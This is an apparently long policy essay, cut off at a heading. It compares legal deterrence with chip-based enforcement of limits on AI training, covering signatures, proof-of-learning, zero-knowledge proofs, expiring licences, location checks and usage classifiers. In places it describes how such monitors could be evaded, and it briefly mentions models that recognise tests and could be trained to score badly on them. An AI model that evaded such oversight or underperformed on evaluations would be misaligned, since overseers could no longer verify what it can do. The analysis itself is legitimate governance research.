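Here p is the probability that the defender responds, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of a successful attack.

Suppose a forbidden model would be worth $100 million to its developer. If the authorities have a 30 per cent chance of catching the developer and taking the model away, the developer's costs and punishment when caught must together exceed about $233 million to deter the attempt. If chips would block the attempt 95 per cent of the time, the prospect of losing a little over $5 million on a failed attempt is enough. Denial, or blocking the attempt, can therefore deter a developer without imposing a large loss. According to Yamashita, punishment usually has a low probability of response and causes severe damage that is hard to estimate in advance, while denial has a high probability and causes modest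 damage that is easier to estimate.

Denial also depends less on working out who is responsible, which is often difficult with cyberattacks (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023, *Beyond deterrence*). A defender can demonstrate a capability in advance more easily than a willingness to punish. For example, a government could invite foreign engineers to attack a locked chip in a laboratory, but it would have no comparable way to prove that it would dissolve its most valuable company.

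Snyder doubted that anyone could completely separate punishment from denial. Police who raid a covert project before it finishes both punish its leaders and deny them the model. A chip that only records a violation makes detection more likely, perhaps nearly certain, but it denies the violator nothing, and somebody still has to respond.

The military comparison also fails in one important respect, because an army controls the weapons it uses to defend a border. A chip that enforces a training limit would sit in a data centre owned by the company or state it was meant to restrain, and that owner could take the chip apart.

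### Code as a regulator

In civilian life, a law against burglary differs from a lock in the same way. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) argued that code (software and hardware) regulates what people do online, alongside law, social norms and markets. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) repeats Lessig's example of a neighbour who is away for the weekend and has left the air conditioning on. Law and good manners discourage a break-in because of what might happen afterwards, but the lock on the door stops the intruder at the time.

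Lessig treated code as a kind of architecture, like a wall or a speed bump. Grimmelmann thinks this comparison underestimates software. Like a wall, software works automatically and takes effect at once, but a programmer can also give it rules of almost any complexity. A speed bump slows an ambulance as much as a racing driver, whereas a program could let the ambulance through. Similarly, a chip could permit inference, small experiments and weather forecasting while blocking large training runs, if somebody could describe each of these precisely enough for a machine to recognise it.

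### What a digital signature guarantees

Cryptography offers some of the strongest technical guarantees, and a digital signature is one example. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. A program combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that message, and changing even one digit of the message makes the check fail.

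Calculating the public key from the private one is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to do the reverse. For one common type of signature, doing the reverse means solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. At the usual key size, the best known methods need about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) steps. Even if each step took only one operation, ten million H100s would need about a billion years.

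The guarantee is that nobody without the private key can forge a signature using a feasible amount of computing, provided the underlying problem is as hard as it appears. For some types of signature, cryptographers have proved, within an idealised model, that anyone who could forge one could also solve that problem. They haven't proved that the problem is hard, but they believe it is, because decades of attempts to solve it have failed. A large enough quantum computer could solve it quickly, so in 2024 the American standards agency approved new types of signature that rest on different problems.

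A 30 per cent chance of catching an offender is a very different kind of assurance from a digital signature. If ten people break the law, about seven escape. The chance of being caught also depends on police budgets, informers and how careful the offenders are, so it can change without anyone noticing. Someone who makes a trillion guesses at a digital signature still has practically no chance of success, even if they are brave or rich enough to ignore the law.

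However, a signature proves very little by itself. Suppose an AI chip signs a statement that it has performed 9 × 10²³ operations for a training run. A chip's statement about itself is called an attestation. The signature shows that something holding the chip's private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the chip counted correctly, or that no other chips helped with the same run.

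### The conditions around the mathematics

To enforce a ban with signatures, a government would first have to write a rule that a machine can test. A chip can count operations, measure how much data it exchanges with other chips, or check that an approved organisation has signed a program, but it can't test whether work "could lead to" superintelligence. Developers may therefore continue the research that legislators wanted to stop, even if the chip enforces its rule perfectly.

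The software then has to implement the rule correctly. Sony's PlayStation 3 was supposed to run only programs that carried Sony's digital signature. Each signature required a fresh random number, but Sony used the same number every time. In 2010 hackers used this mistake to work out the private key with simple algebra, without having to solve the discrete logarithm problem that normally protects it. They could then sign any program they liked.

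A technical guarantee also depends on hardware that resists tampering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss chips that would report their own location, and say the main security problem is protecting the private key. Anyone who extracted the key could make a smuggled chip appear to be where it was supposed to be. The chip's owner might have months to try this in private, using good microscopes.

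Finally, the guarantee has to cover every relevant chip. Chips sold before the rule took effect would lack the mechanism unless someone added it. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several groups of chips in different places, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, could carry out a large training run together. Inspectors who watched only the biggest data centres would miss such a run.

If each of these four conditions independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. If each were 99 per cent likely, the overall chance would be about 96 per cent, and an overall chance of 99 per cent would require about 99.75 per cent for each. Better cryptography would hardly help, because four conditions at 90 per cent each would still give about 66 per cent even if signatures were a billion times harder to forge.

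The percentages are invented, and the assumption that failures are independent is too. One careless manufacturer might cause several failures together, which would raise the chance that everything works to as much as 90 per cent. If failures never coincided, the chance would fall to 60 per cent. Past reliability is a poor guide because a determined opponent looks for the weakest condition.

The 66 per cent is still not directly comparable with the 30 per cent chance of being caught, because the 30 per cent applies to each attempt separately. Suppose ten groups independently attempt a forbidden training run. If the police have a 30 per cent chance of stopping each one in time, their chance of stopping all ten is about six in a million. The technical guarantee has a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten, because it depends on the same conditions for every group, though in the remaining third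 of cases it might stop none. But the threat of prison might persuade nine of the ten groups never to try, which would raise the law's chance of success to 30 per cent.

### Conduct that nobody foresaw

A law can use a term such as "capability research" and leave a court to decide how it applies. According to Grimmelmann, software can't leave such decisions for later because the programmer has to decide in advance how the program will respond to every possible input. The program's response depends only on the facts the programmer thought relevant. A judge can consider information that emerges after the act, but by then a program has already allowed or blocked the act.

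Suppose chips block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer carries out five runs of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, each continuing from the model the last one produced. A chip that counts each run separately will permit all five. A court could read the developer's emails a year later and decide that this was one run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The programmer could add a rule for continued runs, but the developer would then look for a way to pass on what one model had learned without formally continuing its training. Courts deal with similar avoidance in tax cases, but unlike the programmer, they decide after seeing what the taxpayer did.

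In his study of how to verify a research ban, Scher leaves it to others to define restricted research. Human inspectors could start with a provisional definition and refine it as cases arose. Chip designers would need a final definition before manufacture, or at least a secure way to update the rule afterwards. But anyone who could send an update could also weaken the rule, so the update system would become a target.

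Grimmelmann's sharp line between software and human judgement is less convincing now than it was in 2005, because a language model can read a research plan and give an opinion on whether it describes capability research. Scher proposes that AI systems screen code in this way, but warns that they might miss violations or be tricked. A digital signature could prove which model gave the opinion, but not that the opinion was right. Such a system would have some of a court's flexibility but little of the certainty that made a technical guarantee attractive.

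### Failure, bystanders and power

Legal enforcement usually fails one case at a time. If a jury wrongly acquits one researcher, the police can still arrest the next. Grimmelmann argues that software is more prone to sudden and severe failure. An expert who finds a flaw can turn it into a program that anyone can run, so a system that worked perfectly may restrain nobody a few days later. A manufacturer can often fix faulty software with an update, but a flaw in the physical chip may last until the owner replaces the chip, which the owner may not want to do.

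Technical rules also affect innocent people differently. People can break a legal rule when nobody minds, but they can't ignore a restriction built into software. Grimmelmann mentions music buyers who moved to another country and found that songs they had paid for no longer played, although blocking them served no purpose under copyright law. A chip might similarly halt a medical project because its computations resembled the training of a forbidden model. But that would only delay the project, whereas a mistaken prosecution under the American bill could send someone to prison for 20 years. When the restriction on innocent users is minor, a technical lock may well harm them less than a legal threat.

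Some critics of copyright locks proposed an override that would let users break a restriction openly. AI chips could have a similar override, so that a hospital whose computation was blocked could continue immediately while the chip sent inspectors a signed record. The technical guarantee would then expose restricted computations rather than prevent them. That is probably acceptable for small jobs, but with the largest training runs, a dangerous model might already exist by the time inspectors arrived.

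Legislators also vote in public and judges explain their decisions, whereas software can enforce a boundary that the people subject to it can't see. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig points out that programmers choose which values their code protects, so if code is unregulated, that choice is theirs. His main example is a system for certifying facts about people online, which could confirm only that someone is an adult or could disclose their name, address and age every time.

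Designers of AI chips face the same choice. An attestation could reveal only that a run stayed below the limit, or it could expose a company's methods to foreign inspectors. Control of the keys matters even more, because whoever can authorise a computation can also refuse it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Even if the Chinese government agreed to limit training, it would have reason to reject chips that an American company could disable.

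### Digital rights management

Publishers have tried to replace a legal threat with a technical guarantee on a very large scale. Copyright law forbids unauthorised copying, but computers made copying almost free, and suing millions of people was impractical. Digital rights management (DRM) was supposed to let customers enjoy a film, song or book without being able to copy it. In 2020, Smith, a US Copyright Office official, gave Congress typical examples, including code that stops DVDs from playing on unauthorised devices and code that stops readers from copying an ebook's text.

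A typical system encrypts the file and gives the customer a program that decrypts it only during use. This is weak because the customer's machine must contain everything needed to decrypt the file, including the key. Cryptography normally protects a sender and a recipient from an outsider, but here the publisher has to hide the key from the recipient.

DRM fared badly against attacks. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two collaborators released a simple program that broke the DVD system. When an industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, challenged the public to defeat its technologies, researchers reported breaking the ones designed to mark music files. Grimmelmann wrote in 2005 that it was unclear whether any DRM system had ever withstood a serious attack. Customers needed only one flaw in a system, because a copy made by exploiting it was permanently free of the restrictions.

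Later experience was more mixed. In 2009 Apple dropped DRM from the music it sold, but film and television services still use it, and it probably deters casual copying. Microsoft's Xbox One game console, released in 2013, went about a decade without a public method for playing pirated games. Its designers had assumed that the owner would attack the hardware. So a well-funded company that controls both the chip and the software can build a lock that lasts for years, at least against hobbyists.

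Congress made it illegal to break the locks in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Grimmelmann calls the act an "open admission" that lawmakers couldn't trust software alone. He presents it as a response to DRM's failures, but Congress passed it a year before the DVD system was broken, partly to carry out a 1996 treaty. Legislators and publishers had already expected the locks to need legal support. The text, reproduced in *17 U.S.C. § 1201 Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2023), forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a protected work. Other provisions ban the sale of tools for doing so. A first offence committed wilfully and for profit can lead to up to five years in prison.

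The act worked much better against companies than against programs. In 2004 American courts stopped 321 Studios from selling software that copied DVDs, and the company closed, but the Norwegian's program remained easy to find online. Criminal cases could also be hard to win. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer, ElcomSoft, sold a tool that removed restrictions from Adobe ebooks. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him and tried the company. They had to prove that ElcomSoft had deliberately broken the law, and the jury acquitted it.

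The ban on circumvention also applied to people who had no wish to copy anything illegally. As the Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* explains, a bootlegger who copies a DVD commits two violations, infringing the copyright and breaking the lock, but someone who breaks the lock for a lawful reason still commits the second. Congress allowed officials to grant temporary exemptions every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study* (2017) found the law's basic structure sound but recommended wider exemptions for security research and new ones for purposes such as repairing devices and helping people with disabilities read.

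Security research matters most for AI, because a government can't trust technical protections that outsiders aren't allowed to test. In 2001 Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, withdrew a paper on flaws in the music industry's technologies after receiving a legal warning, though he presented it a few months later. If an anti-tampering law for AI chips discouraged such research, less honest people would be left to find the flaws.

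DRM is probably too pessimistic a precedent for large training runs. Breaking one AI chip unlocks only that chip, and a frontier model needs thousands, whereas breaking one DVD player was enough to release a film to the world. Inspectors could also visit data centres and look for damaged seals, while film companies couldn't inspect their customers' homes. However, the people who broke DRM were mostly amateurs, and a covert state project could spend billions of dollars breaking a chip. DRM is a closer precedent for algorithms, because one leaked copy is enough to spread them, as it was with PGP.

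### Why each depends on the other

Few customers would buy a chip that could block them from using it. A manufacturer that added such limits voluntarily would lose sales to one that didn't, so a law would have to require them. Legislators would also have to forbid tampering, stop the sale of unrestricted chips and fund inspectors to check the seals. Without these measures, the condition that every relevant chip is covered would fail immediately. Lockton's *What things regulate?* quotes a remark by Lessig that applies here: each kind of constraint "can support or oppose the others".

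Enforcing a legal limit also depends heavily on technical evidence. Without it, prosecutors trying to prove that a company had exceeded 10²⁵ operations would have to rely on logs the company could rewrite. Signed records from the chips would make the case much simpler and could also clear an innocent company. They would also make violations more likely to be detected, which might improve compliance more than longer prison sentences would.

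People who would rely mainly on law can argue that research is the hardest thing to stop, and that a machine can't recognise forbidden research in a notebook or a small experiment. Law also applies to people who share methods, finance covert projects or recruit for them, and legislators can correct its mistakes. Most importantly, a government could enact a law now, whereas Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification mechanisms they studied needed years of research and development. They also noted that physical inspection of data centres, which requires legal access but no new chips, could often substitute for the missing technology.

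The argument for relying mainly on technology is that one violation could be fatal and no criminal law deters everyone. Chips that block forbidden training runs would stop fanatics, executives who expect a pardon, and AI systems that can't be imprisoned. They could also help governments that don't trust each other's courts, because American and Chinese engineers could test the same device and check the same signatures. This argument is strongest for large training runs on chips that inspectors know about, and much weaker for small experiments.

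## What can cryptography, chips and software prove or prevent today?

Some of the technology for enforcing a limit on AI training already exists. Nvidia and Huawei have introduced or announced secure modes for their chips, and AI companies filter what people ask their models to do. But these products mostly protect a company from outsiders, whereas inspectors need technology that works even if the data centre's owner tries to defeat it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the hardest case, in which a government and its companies cheat together. It concludes that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

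People who draft international agreements seem to expect this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven call for on-site inspectors, but only four include cryptographic proofs of training, and only three would have inspectors re-run the work that developers declare.

### Re-running part of a training run

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues described proof-of-learning, a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. Two years later the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit turned the idea into a plan for policing large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared run each snapshot came from.

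To let inspectors check a training run, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, with a list of the data used in between. The developer then calculates a hash of each saved stage, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and gives the hashes to the inspectors. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the model, but they let inspectors detect whether the developer has changed the saved files later. After receiving the hashes, the inspectors pick some segments of the run at random. They get the starting weights, data and code for those segments, repeat the training and compare their result with the saved one. Inspectors have to accept small differences, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

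If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a run's segments are false and a verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the run. If a developer divides a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into 100,000 segments, 300 of them amount to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a hundred H100s could repeat in a little over eight hours at full speed.

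Smaller lies are much harder to catch. If only 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, inspectors who make 300 checks have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and they need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. In a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 per cent is 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. Even 0.1 per cent of the run is enough compute for many experiments with new algorithms.

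The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs exposed only half of false segments, 300 checks would catch a cheat about 78 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. This matters because, as *SciCheck* (2026) notes, researchers have shown that a cheat can produce records that pass the original proof-of-learning check for less than the cost of honest training.

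Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud responded in 2023 with extra tests. One uses the fact that a model usually does slightly better on data it has just seen than on data it hasn't reached yet. If the developer's list is accurate, each saved stage should fit the data listed just before it unusually well. These tests caught the attacks then known, but Scher thinks the methods need more research before inspectors can use them. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise classes proof-of-learning as requiring research and development.

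Storage is another obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes, so 100,000 saved stages would take up 20 petabytes. *SciCheck* describes a way to check scientists' models with less storage. The scientist hashes all the stages from one epoch, or pass through the training data, then combines those hashes into a single hash. After the inspectors draw their sample, the scientist keeps only the chosen segments, so storage never exceeds one epoch's stages. This greatly reduces storage when a model is trained on fifty passes through a small dataset. It would help much less with a large language model, which typically sees most of its data only once or a few times.

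Other software automates the record-keeping. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that hashes and signs the records of a training job while the job runs. So far the prototype handles only fairly simple tasks with tables and images, which are much less demanding than training a frontier model.

The inspectors would also handle a company's most valuable secrets, so both sides have to agree on where the re-run takes place. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the chips, while the country under inspection controls the surrounding building and makes sure little more than a verdict leaves it. They list building such clusters as work still to do.

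Inspectors who re-run a computation have its code, so they can check more than its size. Scher suggests that they look in the code for new training methods. A covert project might discover a method on a few hidden chips but need a large, monitored data centre to exploit it, and inspectors might then notice the undeclared algorithm. They still couldn't learn from the code why somebody had run a permitted experiment, and re-running declared work reveals nothing about work the developer didn't declare.

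### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A company could use one to prove its model's test score without showing inspectors the weights.

In a simplified version, the developer encodes every number in the calculation as part of a polynomial, an expression such as x³ + 2x + 5. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 1,000 are equal for at most 1,000 values of x. So if the developer falsified a single number, an inspector who picked x at random from 10¹⁸ possible values would have at most a one in 10¹⁵ chance of missing it. By comparison, inspectors who re-ran 300 segments out of 100,000 would miss a single false segment 99.7 per cent of the time.

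The drawback is that proofs of training are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one step of training for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Training a large language model takes many thousands of much bigger steps. *zkLLMPoT* therefore proves how well the finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it.

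In the protocol, the auditor first chooses a way to score the model, such as how well it predicts the next word. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't train the model on them. Finally, the developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, though the two tests covered different amounts of work.

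These times are short, but ordinary inference is far faster. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model performs about two operations per weight. A model with 13 billion weights therefore needs about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations to read 512 tokens, the length Liang and colleagues used to time verification. An H100 at full speed could do that in 0.013 seconds, which would make the proof roughly 10,000 times slower than inference. This ratio is rough because the timings omit some operations, the hardware may differ and chips rarely run at full speed.

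If proofs of training had the same ratio, 10,000 H100s that trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours would take about 32 years to prove the training run. Proving only 300 of the run's 100,000 segments would still take about 30 times as long as the training.

For now, these proofs are better suited to a law that limits models' capabilities than to one that limits training FLOP, because the auditor knows the model's design, and so its number of weights, but not how long the developer trained it. But a developer under a ban would want a low score. The order of the steps prevents the developer from preparing for particular questions, but not from training a model to do badly on anything that looks like a test, or from presenting a weaker model than the one in use.

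### Chips that sign for their own work

An attestation takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, because inspectors trust the chip instead of checking its arithmetic. It depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can record which program, weights and data the chip used, and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner can't read.

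Confidential Computing, a related feature, protects data while the chip processes it. Each party encrypts its own data and approves the program that will use it. The chip runs only that program and signs the result. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to test models confidentially. Baker and colleagues also mention a limited, open-source version of certificates that state which code and data produced a model.

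Inspectors would need a complete set of these certificates, which is harder to guarantee than their authenticity. A company could delete a certificate that revealed a forbidden job, or turn the feature off while running one. Baker and colleagues outline a design, not yet implemented, in which secure boot is permanent and inspectors examine random chips for signs of tampering.

Security researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products. If existing chips turned out to be too weak, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors might also distrust a chip because a rival country designed it. They could take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and compare the circuits with the published design, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check that the two match.

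If the hardware were secure, attestation would give more precise information than any other method, including the number of operations and the exact program. But a hash identifies a program without showing what it is being used for, so a weather forecaster and an AI researcher who ran the same code would receive identical certificates.

### Licences that expire

A chip could also block a violation instead of recording it. It would work normally only while it held a renewable licence signed by the authorities, and would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. The owner could load the licence as a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. If a chip disappeared or its owner broke the rules, the authorities wouldn't renew the licence.

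Monthly licences would last too long. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousand H100s about 12 days at full speed, and ten thousand would need 28 hours, so either cluster could finish before its licences expired. The authorities could instead license each chip for a fixed number of operations. If the limit were 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten thousand chips could complete only a tenth of the forbidden run before they needed new licences. But an honest owner who kept the chips busy would have to renew about every three hours.

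A simple licence limits only how much a chip computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design meant to separate training from inference, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). It puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. This processor would count operations without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data, and help prove that the chip had not performed certain operations. In some versions the case destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

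In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of the FlexHEG within two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the FlexHEG as a proposal in April 2026. A lack of money may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected to spend another $2–10 million on hardware mechanisms in 2025. These are very small sums for the chip industry.

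To reassure countries such as China that distrust American control, several governments could share the key that signs the licences, so that none could approve a run alone. But each could then block even a lawful run. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a few of the owner's machines issue the licences while foreign inspectors monitor all communication with those machines. The inspectors would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

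### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message quickly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within four milliseconds of sending the message, and the signal went by fibre, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's private key to another machine.

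Of these mechanisms, location checks are the closest to appearing in American law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

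Accounts differ on what the act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a statement from a congressional committee that supports the act, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea reports that companies would not have to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), supports the looser reading. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be location signals or periodic audits at the customer's site. According to Eastland, the text changed little in the final negotiations.

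Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects to the word "periodic", because owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Random or short-notice visits would fix this, and the quoted text does not appear to forbid them.

Industry statements conflict on whether location tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

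Even a strict rule for tracking chip locations would do little to enforce a ban on AI research, because it would apply only to exported chips and not to those in American data centres, where much frontier training takes place. Inspectors would also learn only where a chip was, not whether it was training a model or answering users' questions.

### Telling training from inference

Under the MIRI draft, existing models could stay in use while large new training runs stopped, so inspectors would first have to tell whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, until they can rely on mechanisms built into the chips.

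The simplest way to separate training from generating text is to limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. In large training runs, groups of chips repeatedly exchange their adjustments to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of adjustments at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. Chips that generate 100,000 tokens of text a second send out less than half a megabyte a second. An outside connection limited to one megabyte a second would carry the text easily, but one exchange of adjustments would take more than two days.

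Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. They think this setup would need only minor changes to existing equipment and wouldn't require anyone to reveal code. But the 128 chips could still train a model by themselves. At full speed, 128 H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in 22 hours and 10²⁴ in three months.

Inspectors could learn more by recording the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later require the operator to show that its declared jobs account for exactly that traffic. Traffic that no declared job explains would suggest a hidden job. The proposal does not try to determine whether the declared jobs are lawful.

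Devices between individual chips would reveal more than devices at the edge of the building, but Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the data centre's most advanced hardware to make room for them. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm from the traffic that the chips ran only the declared job, which is still a research problem.

Power meters are easier to fit. Chips in a training run often work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while power use during inference depends more on how many people are using the model. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult against a state that wants to disguise its work, but think it could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less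 clear. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, which means that long stretches of training consist of inference.

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors use the meters mainly to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, then subtract the jobs they had already checked. Inspectors would be suspicious if a declared job took longer than necessary or used too much power. But small errors add up in a large data centre. Ten thousand H100s have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 5 per cent of that is uncertain, inspectors can't account for 360,000 chip-hours, enough at full speed for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than the largest run the MIRI draft would allow.

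More meters would reduce the error, but inspectors might need one for every chip, and there are millions. Baker and colleagues conclude that the method best suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of hidden computing.

None of these measurements shows what a model is being used for. A model that summarises medical records and one that designs its own successor can run on the same chips, use the same power and send out similar amounts of text.

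### Six layers of checks

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues combine six layers. Three are technical and three rely on people. They divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

1. Did the declared computations happen as described?
2. Did those computations follow the rules?
3. Did the known data centres do anything else?
4. Are there any other data centres?

Each layer should be enough on its own to answer all four questions. This is a demanding standard, because a cheat will target the question on which the layer is weakest. A layer with a 90 per cent chance of exposing cheating on three of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the fourth would offer only about 30 per cent protection.

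| Layer | How it works | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Owners and suppliers may tamper with them, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Matching traffic to declared jobs, and redesigning hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total computing and re-run samples of declared work | Forged records and imprecise totals |
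| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers independently had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, one violation in 64 would escape all six, and one in eight would escape the three that rely on people. Layers can also protect one another. For example, a state that wanted to weaken the security of its chips would need engineers to do it, and one of them might tell the inspectors.

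The assumption of independence is optimistic, though. A small, well-guarded team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and all three human layers would weaken if AI systems replaced most of the engineers.

The layers also spread trust among different suppliers and institutions, so neither side would have to accept the other's chips, devices or witnesses as its only evidence. An American inspector who didn't trust a Chinese chip could still use a meter from an American factory. Chinese engineers would examine the meter's design beforehand and take apart a few samples to check for spying equipment.

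Baker and colleagues mostly describe how ready each layer is without giving dates. Governments could start the three human layers with relatively little preparation. Engineers would have to build prototypes of the technical layers and test them in pilot programmes, and leading security experts would have to attack them, before factories could produce them. In 2025, most of the specific problems that Baker and colleagues listed were receiving little or no research. Even the finished system would cover only projects that used thousands of chips for several months, because smaller projects could fall within its margins of error.

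### Controls on the models themselves

If AI systems can do the forbidden research, inspectors also need to know which models a chip runs and what people ask those models to do. One option is an allowlist, which lets chips run only approved models. Scher prefers this to a list of banned models because testers can't reliably show that an unfamiliar model is unable to do restricted research.

A chip could recognise an approved model by the hash of its weights. But the hash changes whenever the weights change, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own records would have to get the new version approved. The chip would also have to prove to inspectors which model it was running. That is difficult today because much of the software and hardware is proprietary.

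The models on the list should not be able to do the forbidden research. Developers can leave the relevant material out of the training data, train a finished model to lose a skill (called unlearning), or train it to refuse certain requests. Scher considers all three methods unreliable at present. He also suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research.

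A percentage limit still allows a great deal of code. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and 5 per cent of that is 750 billion. A much lower limit might work better but would make the model bad at programming, which is one of the main things companies pay for. The tests can also show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one, especially as newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

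The remaining option is to watch how people use a model. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system, checks the prompts, the model's answers and the model's use of other software, and flags anything that looks like restricted research. AI companies already use classifiers to catch other prohibited uses, so Scher expects adding AI research to the list to be only slightly difficult. But users or models may find ways to disguise the work.

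False alarms would be a serious problem because forbidden requests would be rare. A service might receive a billion requests a day, of which 10,000 involve restricted research. A classifier that caught 99 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 10 million alarms a day, and only about one in a thousand would be correct. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by looking for users with many flagged requests over several weeks, since a research project takes more than one request.

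Classifiers come closer than any chip or meter to detecting a user's purpose, because they analyze what the user writes. Users can still mislead them by lying about that purpose.

Classifiers also work only where inspectors can confirm they are running. Inference needs relatively few chips, so Scher thinks classifiers would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. A company would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that no request had bypassed the classifier than to add another forbidden subject to it.

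## How much capability research fits below any limit on computing power?

Chip monitoring works best against projects that use thousands of chips, but someone looking for a better training algorithm may need only a few. A limit on computing power therefore slows AI much less if better methods can be invented with few chips.

### What 36 past innovations cost

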